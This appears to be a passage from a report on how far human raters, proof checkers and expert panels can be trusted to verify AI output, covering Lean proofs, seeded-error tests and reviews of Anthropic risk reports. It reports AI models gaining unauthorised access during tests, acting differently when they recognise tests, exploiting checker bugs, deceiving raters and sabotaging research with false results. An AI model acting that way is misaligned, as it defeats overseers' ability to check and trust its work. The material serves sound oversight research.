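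One experiment tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, on mathematics. Each model wrote and answered one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The model's own answer had to survive criticism, which removed questions that had no sound answer. The other models then answered the question, and the model that had written it either accepted or criticized each answer. A critic could also object that an answer left out steps needed to check it. The answer failed if that objection was upheld, so vague answers could fail too.

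The two models could debate an objection for up to five turns each. A panel of the remaining models then voted on it, and people decided only when the panel wasn't unanimous. The human judges had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, could use any tool, including language models, and could skip objections outside their competence. They spent about 90 hours on the objections in total.

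The resulting ranking agreed well with the models' results in three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). When Marro and colleagues had each model decide the objections instead, it agreed with the people in 87% to 93% of cases. GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at solving the problems, agreed in 93%. This suggests that deciding a narrow dispute takes much less skill than answering the question, which is encouraging for human raters. But judging by the percentages, the sample appears to have been only 61 disputes, and these may have been easy for a weak model because the debate had already made the error plain.

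The ranking is a fairly easy test, since it includes models several years apart in ability. The experiment had no answer key, so it doesn't show how many of the surviving answers were wrong. How strongly survival suggests that an answer is right depends on the share of wrong answers that survive. If people never uphold a false objection, every right answer survives, and the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by that share. The ratio is 5 when critics expose 80% of wrong answers and 2 when they expose half. A developer could measure the share by hiding known errors in some answers and counting how many the critics expose.

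Critics may also all miss the same error. If every model treats a false theorem as true, none will object to an answer that uses it, and the error will never be brought to the person deciding disputes. Marro and colleagues accept that better critics may later refute an answer that today's critics could not.

Marro and colleagues' method works only where a wrong answer contains an error that someone can show in a short excerpt, such as a counterexample, a failed test or a contradiction. Mathematics and programming often meet this condition. Literature summaries partly meet it, because a critic can name an important paper that the summary omits. Advice on choosing a career mostly doesn't, and they advise against using the method for subjective questions.

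### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a proof checker can remove the need for anyone to judge a proof. The most widely used is probably Lean, a programming language in which people or models write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. According to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), no researcher can personally verify every result she builds on, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. With a formal proof, they have little need to rely on either.

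OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how much this helps and what people still have to do. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

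OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected a step that depended on a wrong sign, while a human reader can easily miss one in a long calculation. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls normal for research mathematics.

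Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement matches the paper's claim. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. Statements that are accidentally too weak are more dangerous. If someone had limited a, b and c to numbers between 1 and 100, Lean would accept a correct proof of something far less interesting than Fermat's theorem.

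The mismatch can also be simpler. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean hasn't confirmed the main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who took the presence of Lean code as confirmation of the main result would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

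Comparing the two statements may take a few minutes or a great deal of work. A mathematician who knows Lean can read the two lines of the Fermat example and spot the problem. But in October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that they are right. That is sensible, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

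Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena reported that people still hadn't done these checks systematically, though its author had no reason to expect failures.

### Whether the checker itself is right

Proof checkers can have bugs. In 2026, people using AI models found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some mathematicians worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he hasn't seen a model do this unless somebody asked it to.

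The response was to use several checkers that are unlikely to share a bug. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that checks a proof with all of them. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche accepts only consistent mathematics. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it.

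Human raters rarely make independent errors. Two historians judging the same chemistry answer are likely to make the same mistake. Proof-checking kernels written in different programming languages probably won't share a bug. When several kernels check a proof and the formal statement is correct, the false positive rate is close to zero, regardless of the proof's length or author.

Running the check can be difficult in practice. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code, and the author of the Xena post ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic had lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

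### Questions that allow a formal check

This kind of check is possible when people can state the claim exactly and it follows from agreed definitions. Most of pure mathematics meets both conditions, although the definitions may not exist in Lean yet. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Lean's standard library.

Proofs can also settle some questions about software. A programmer can state exactly that a sorting program should return the same items in order, and a proof can then cover every possible input, whereas tests cover only some. Stating exactly what a program for hospital appointments should do is much harder, and a proof doesn't help if the specification leaves out something patients need.

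Lean can't fully check answers to questions about the world, though it may be able to check parts of them. It can confirm that a drug dose follows from a patient's weight and a formula, but not that the formula suits this patient. A lawyer could write out a statute as formal rules, but a court may read it differently. Lean could also confirm that 2-bromopropane follows from Markovnikov's rule. But a person or a model has to supply an assumption about whether the rule applies when peroxides are present, and someone who knows chemistry would have to check it.

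## Human judgment as evidence in a safety case

Where nobody can check a system's work formally, a developer who wants to argue that it is safe often has to rely on people who have looked at what it produces. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Competent people examined the system's output.
2. They would have noticed a serious fault.
3. They noticed none.
4. So there probably is none.

A safety case may argue that a system has no serious faults because raters would have noticed them and reported none. People accept arguments of this form every day, for instance from building inspectors. But whether raters would have noticed is an empirical question, and the answer depends on their false positive rate, which here means the share of seriously faulty outputs that they accept. Developers seldom measure this rate, and without it nobody can tell how strongly the lack of reported faults supports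 the safety case.

Raters may truthfully report that they looked carefully and found no serious fault, but how much this lowers the chance of a fault depends on how often they accept faulty outputs. Suppose an output has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault before anyone reads it, and the raters never object to sound outputs. If they accept 5% of faulty outputs, finding nothing lowers the chance of a fault to 0.6%. If they accept 40%, the chance falls only to 4%. If they accept 65%, as Wen and colleagues' raters did with one trained model's wrong answers, it falls only to 7%.

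Arguments about catastrophes need much more accurate raters than that. To reduce the chance of a serious fault from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, raters could miss only about 1% of such faults.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how many outputs people examined. If raters read 300 random outputs and find no faults, then probably no more than about 1% of all outputs contain a fault they would notice. If raters miss 65% of serious faults, about 3% of outputs could still contain one.

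The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a real search of this kind. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed in the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the red-teaming group, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

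Even if the staff overlooked nothing, finding no misuse in a sample of 30 is compatible with misuse in up to about 9% of the 378. This matters because Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. The conclusion about the millions of chats that no person read depends on how often Sonnet 5 failed to flag something harmful.

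### When an expert's impression deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong. Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuition worked, such as the commanders of firefighting companies. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), name two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition:

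- The situation must offer valid cues, meaning that things a person can observe are reliably connected to what is true or what happens next.
- The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. People who forecast the price of individual stocks don't meet the first condition, so experience doesn't help them much.

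Fluent, consistent and well-referenced writing is probably a fair sign that a person knows the subject, because it is hard to produce without that knowledge. It is a weaker sign when raters judge unfamiliar AI output, because models can write this way whether or not they are right. Training on ratings can weaken it further by removing the mistakes that people notice. The cues may also change with each new model, so what a rater learned from the last one may not apply.

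Feedback is scarce too, since raters normally don't see the correct answers, and the feedback they do get can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid and tested them by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. A company that paid raters for agreeing with one another would create a milder version of this problem, because raters who shared a mistake would take the payment as a sign that they were right.

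Real experts can also be skilled at one part of their job and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. For example, auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at recognising signs of fraud. An engineer who reviews colleagues' code has years of feedback on honest mistakes but probably very little on code written to hide a flaw. It is hard for her, or anyone watching her, to see where her skill ends. Her confidence isn't a reliable sign, since people can feel equally sure of skilled and unskilled intuitions.

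These conditions apply only when a verdict is based on an impression, as "nothing looked wrong" usually is. A rater who multiplies two factors or runs a test to check an answer doesn't need intuition.

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed the evidence on experts who estimate the risk of major accidents. They concluded that expert judgment plausibly deserves special weight, but only when it concerns well-understood local causal mechanisms. Experts have the clearest advantage when a few physical laws from one field determine the outcome. When nobody knows the answer in advance, experts tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

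Major accidents are also too rare for anyone to learn much from them. Some safety standards require failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate, so the people who estimate those rates never find out how accurate their estimates were. Rae and Alexander argue that such an estimate is in practice an endorsement of the design and the process behind it, even when the expert states it as a probability.

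A chemist who judges whether peroxides change the product of a reaction understands the mechanism involved. Whether a model will ever give a stranger useful help with a chemical weapon depends on the stranger, the safeguards and the model's behaviour in future conversations. Her training covers only part of that question, but a safety case has to answer all of it.

### Adding more raters

Having several raters vote on each answer can make errors more likely if each rater accepts more than half of wrong answers. Suppose five people judge each answer independently and the majority decides. If each accepts 65% of wrong answers, the majority will accept a given wrong answer 76% of the time. Voting helps if each rater accepts fewer than half. At 40% each, for example, the majority will accept a wrong answer 32% of the time.

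The table assumes that each rater also accepts 80% of right answers. The last two columns show the share of wrong answers accepted, with the likelihood ratio of an acceptance in brackets.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Right answers accepted | If each rater accepts 65% of wrong answers | If each rater accepts 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater accepts | 80% | 65% (1.2) | 40% (2.0) |
| At least three of five accept | 94% | 76% (1.2) | 32% (3.0) |
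| All five accept | 33% | 12% (2.8) | 1% (32) |

With the weaker raters, a majority vote of five people is no better evidence than one person's verdict, because it accepts more right answers and more wrong ones in almost the same proportion. Requiring all five to accept works much better, but it rejects two-thirds of the right answers. A developer who has to rule out a disaster may tolerate this, because someone can look into the objections afterwards.

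This assumes the raters make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that 30% of wrong answers fool everyone on the panel, and each rater independently accepts one in seven of the rest. Each rater still accepts 40% of wrong answers overall, but the rule requiring all five to accept now lets through 30% of wrong answers instead of 1%. Increasing the panel to a hundred raters would not help.

Averaging numerical estimates doesn't remove a shared error either. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that complicated ways of combining judgments predict risk better than simple ones.

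Using more raters measures what raters think more reliably. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports simulations based on real ratings of toxicity and chatbot safety. The usual three to five raters per example were often too few to compare models reliably, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. The study examines how reproducible human opinions are, so it can't show whether they are correct. It does show that a majority vote hides disagreement, because a unanimous verdict and a three-to-two split get the same label. This matters in a safety review, where the two dissenters may have noticed something the other three missed.

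### Agreement and accuracy

Raters' agreement is easier to measure than their accuracy because measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers. High overall agreement can look reassuring even when the raters hardly agree about faults.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists from the papers' subfields judge 2,960 criticisms taken from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the reviews, and AI agents based on three models wrote the others. The scientists spent 469 hours on the task. Two of them independently judged 908 of the criticisms and agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct.

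Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The scientists marked roughly nine out of ten criticisms as correct. Two people doing that at random would agree about 80% of the time, so kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.28.

Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.82. They point out that kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all verdicts fall into one category, which is a fair objection to kappa as a general measure of reliability. The estimated chance agreement here is about 20% under AC1 and 80% under kappa, and the data alone can't settle which estimate is better.

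The counts are more informative than either measure. They imply that the two scientists agreed that 743 criticisms were correct and 36 were incorrect, and split on 129. Most of the 85.8% agreement therefore comes from criticisms that neither scientist disputed. When at least one of them thought a criticism was incorrect, the other agreed in only 36 of 165 cases (22%).

This problem would be worse for a panel that reviews mostly sound output. If two raters read 1,000 outputs and each flags five that the other doesn't, they agree on 99% of the outputs even though they don't agree on a single fault. Kim's scientists also agreed only 60% of the time when rating a criticism's significance on a three-level scale. Raters for a safety case have to judge significance too, because a safety case concerns serious faults.

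Better agreement wouldn't have established accuracy either, since the study had no answer key. Two people who accept everything always agree.

The same study casts some doubt on whether competent people would have noticed a fault. On average, one human reviewer raised only about 26% of the criticisms that another reviewer of the same paper had raised. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in none of the human reviews, and the scientists judged nearly half of these correct, highly significant and well supported. So the reviewers a leading journal had chosen for a paper, usually three, often failed to mention something important.

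Reviewers may notice problems they don't mention, and many criticisms concern matters of choice, such as an extra comparison the reviewer would have liked. A rater told to look for one specific danger should do better. But replacing people with several models probably wouldn't help. AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms far more than people did (21% of pairs against 3%), so models on a panel are more likely than people to miss the same problems.

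### Measuring a panel with seeded errors

A developer can measure a panel's false positive rate by planting known faults among the outputs it reviews, much as Huang and colleagues hid claims of known status among those their specialists checked. The panel should review these items with the same time, tools and voting rule as the rest.

If the panel misses a share m of such errors, the chance that it catches all n of them is

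(1 − m)ⁿ

If a panel's miss rate m is 5%, its chance of catching all 60 seeded errors is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So if a panel does catch all 60, we can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 5% of errors like these. When a panel catches every seeded error, dividing 3 by the number of seeded errors gives nearly the same upper limit.

| Seeded errors | Missed | Upper limit on the false positive rate (95% confidence) |
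|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 5 | 17% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The seeded errors have to be of different kinds, since sixty versions of one trick test little more than whether the panel knows that trick. The developer also needs to include answers known to be correct, because a panel that rejects everything would catch every seeded error.

Small tests provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discusses four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth case. The company then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and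 no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is a useful check, like a test with four seeded errors. But a scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, so the scan might be worse at finding incidents that looked different.

The more basic weakness is that planted errors may be easier to catch than a capable model's own. A person who plants an error has to think of it first, while a model trained on ratings may have learned to make the mistakes that raters overlook. Suppose a panel misses 5% of planted errors but 65% of the errors a model has learned in this way. If half of the model's errors are of this kind and the rest are as easy to catch as planted ones, the panel misses 35% of the model's errors, seven times the rate measured in the test.

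Risk analysts have argued about a similar problem for decades. In the Classical Method, which scientists used throughout the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know. The experts who do well are then given more weight on the real question. Rae and Alexander describe the dispute over whether this works. Bolger and Rowe argue that the seed questions mostly reward skill at expressing probabilities, and see no reason to expect that skill to carry over to the real question. Cooke replies that the aim is to find people whose stated certainty matches how often they are right, and sees no reason why they would lose that skill on the real question.

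Professor Burgman, who works on biosecurity risk, says in Pursuit's *Harnessing the power of experts* that the only guide to how well someone will judge an unknown fact is their past performance on similar questions. For AI output, it is hard to know which questions are similar.

A developer can narrow the gap by seeding real mistakes that a model made and somebody caught later, rather than invented ones, although this excludes mistakes that nobody has caught. A model trained to deceive the raters, like the sneaky prover in OpenAI's experiments with mathematics, could write mistakes that are harder to catch. Seeded errors should also be rare, because people who find a fault in every third item presumably look harder than people who find one in a thousand. Even so, nobody can plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of, so a seeded-error test is better at showing that a panel is bad than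 that it is good.

### Staff surveys and outside reviews

Developers already use expert opinion in their published safety arguments. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The tests used on earlier models had become too easy to be conclusive, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

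METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The problems are set out in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same.
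- The survey's title and opening lines presented it as a way to rule out a dangerous level of capability. The key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five people at first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, which could have put pressure on them to lower their estimates.
- METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately.

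Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard. Still, following up only the worrying answers can bias a result even if everyone is polite and honest, because some of the other eleven might have raised their estimates if asked to reconsider.

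The survey shows that the claim that raters noticed no problems can be false even if they would have noticed any that existed. A safety case usually relies on someone's summary of what the raters said, which may be wrong.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "below 1%". Its doubts about calibration also apply to other self-reports, such as the 50% boost in productivity that Anthropic employees credited to Claude.

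Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes a more explicit argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. One of its numbered claims is that, given Anthropic's assessment of the models, severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is unlikely. This again depends on whether the people and tools involved would have noticed it. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, in which case the behaviour people examined may not be typical. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

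Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also weren't confident that the methods behind the assessment would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

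The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

In November, METR published two assessments based on much more access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up their work. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, even for researchers who had seen all of it.

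Outside readers are now in much the same position as a non-expert rater. They can see METR's conclusion and part of its reasoning, but they can't check the most important evidence. METR's independence is a good reason to give its view more weight than Anthropic's, but it's hard to say how much more, because reviews like these are too new to have a track record.

### A safety case built on debate

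Marie Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, propose an argument that doesn't require people to judge every output unaided. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, and the safety case then rests on four claims:

- The agent has become good at debate.
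- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest while the company is using it.
- The company uses it in a way that can tolerate some errors.

Human judgment matters most for the claim that an agent that debates well is honest. If people reliably fall for a certain kind of false argument, an agent can become good at debate by using it. The relevant measurement is therefore how often judges side with the wrong debater after a strong false argument, not their average accuracy. Debate experiments with human judges have had modest and uneven results, which don't yet support the claim.

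The design sensibly tolerates some errors. The judges don't need a false positive rate near zero if no single false result can cause a disaster and other researchers will repeat the important experiments. But this only works for harm that builds up slowly, not when one accepted output, such as a change to a security system, could do irreversible damage.

Buhl and colleagues present their work as a sketch and list the open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument could be convincing.

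### Reasons to keep human judgment

Some claims in a safety case can be tested only by human judgment. Anthropic's August report includes the claim that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning roughly that it has considered the important ways its models could cause a catastrophe. There is no answer key for this claim, and no program can check it. People who know about security, biology or the company's own systems can at least say what they think is missing.

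A weak verdict also has some value if the developer allows for the panel's errors. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true, and a panel that accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones accepts it. The probability rises to 89%. Two more equally strong sources of evidence, perhaps automated monitoring and a record of past use, would raise it to 97% if the errors of all three were independent. A developer who assumed that the panel never accepts a false claim would have treated the claim as certain once the panel accepted it.

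A rater's objection is often better evidence than her acceptance. When she points to a specific fault, other people can check whether it is real, so it no longer matters how many faults she usually misses. Kahneman and Klein say that one mark of real expertise is the ability to sense when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern. Nobody had measured the accuracy of the expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but they were right, and a majority vote would have overruled an objection like theirs.

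Rae and Alexander similarly suggest that experts spend less effort quantifying a risk and more describing its sources, the safeguards and the quality of the evidence. Where experts disagree, a safety case should report the disagreement, since it shows how uncertain the conclusion is.

To draw out such objections, Kahneman and Klein recommend what Klein calls a premortem. Team members imagine that their plan has gone ahead and ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. The method is meant to bring out doubts that people tend to suppress once their organisation has committed to a plan. A developer could ask a panel to do the same with a model it is about to release. Anthropic surveyed staff about abilities they didn't expect to see. In a premortem, staff would instead assume that the model had turned out to be dangerous and explain what everyone had missed.
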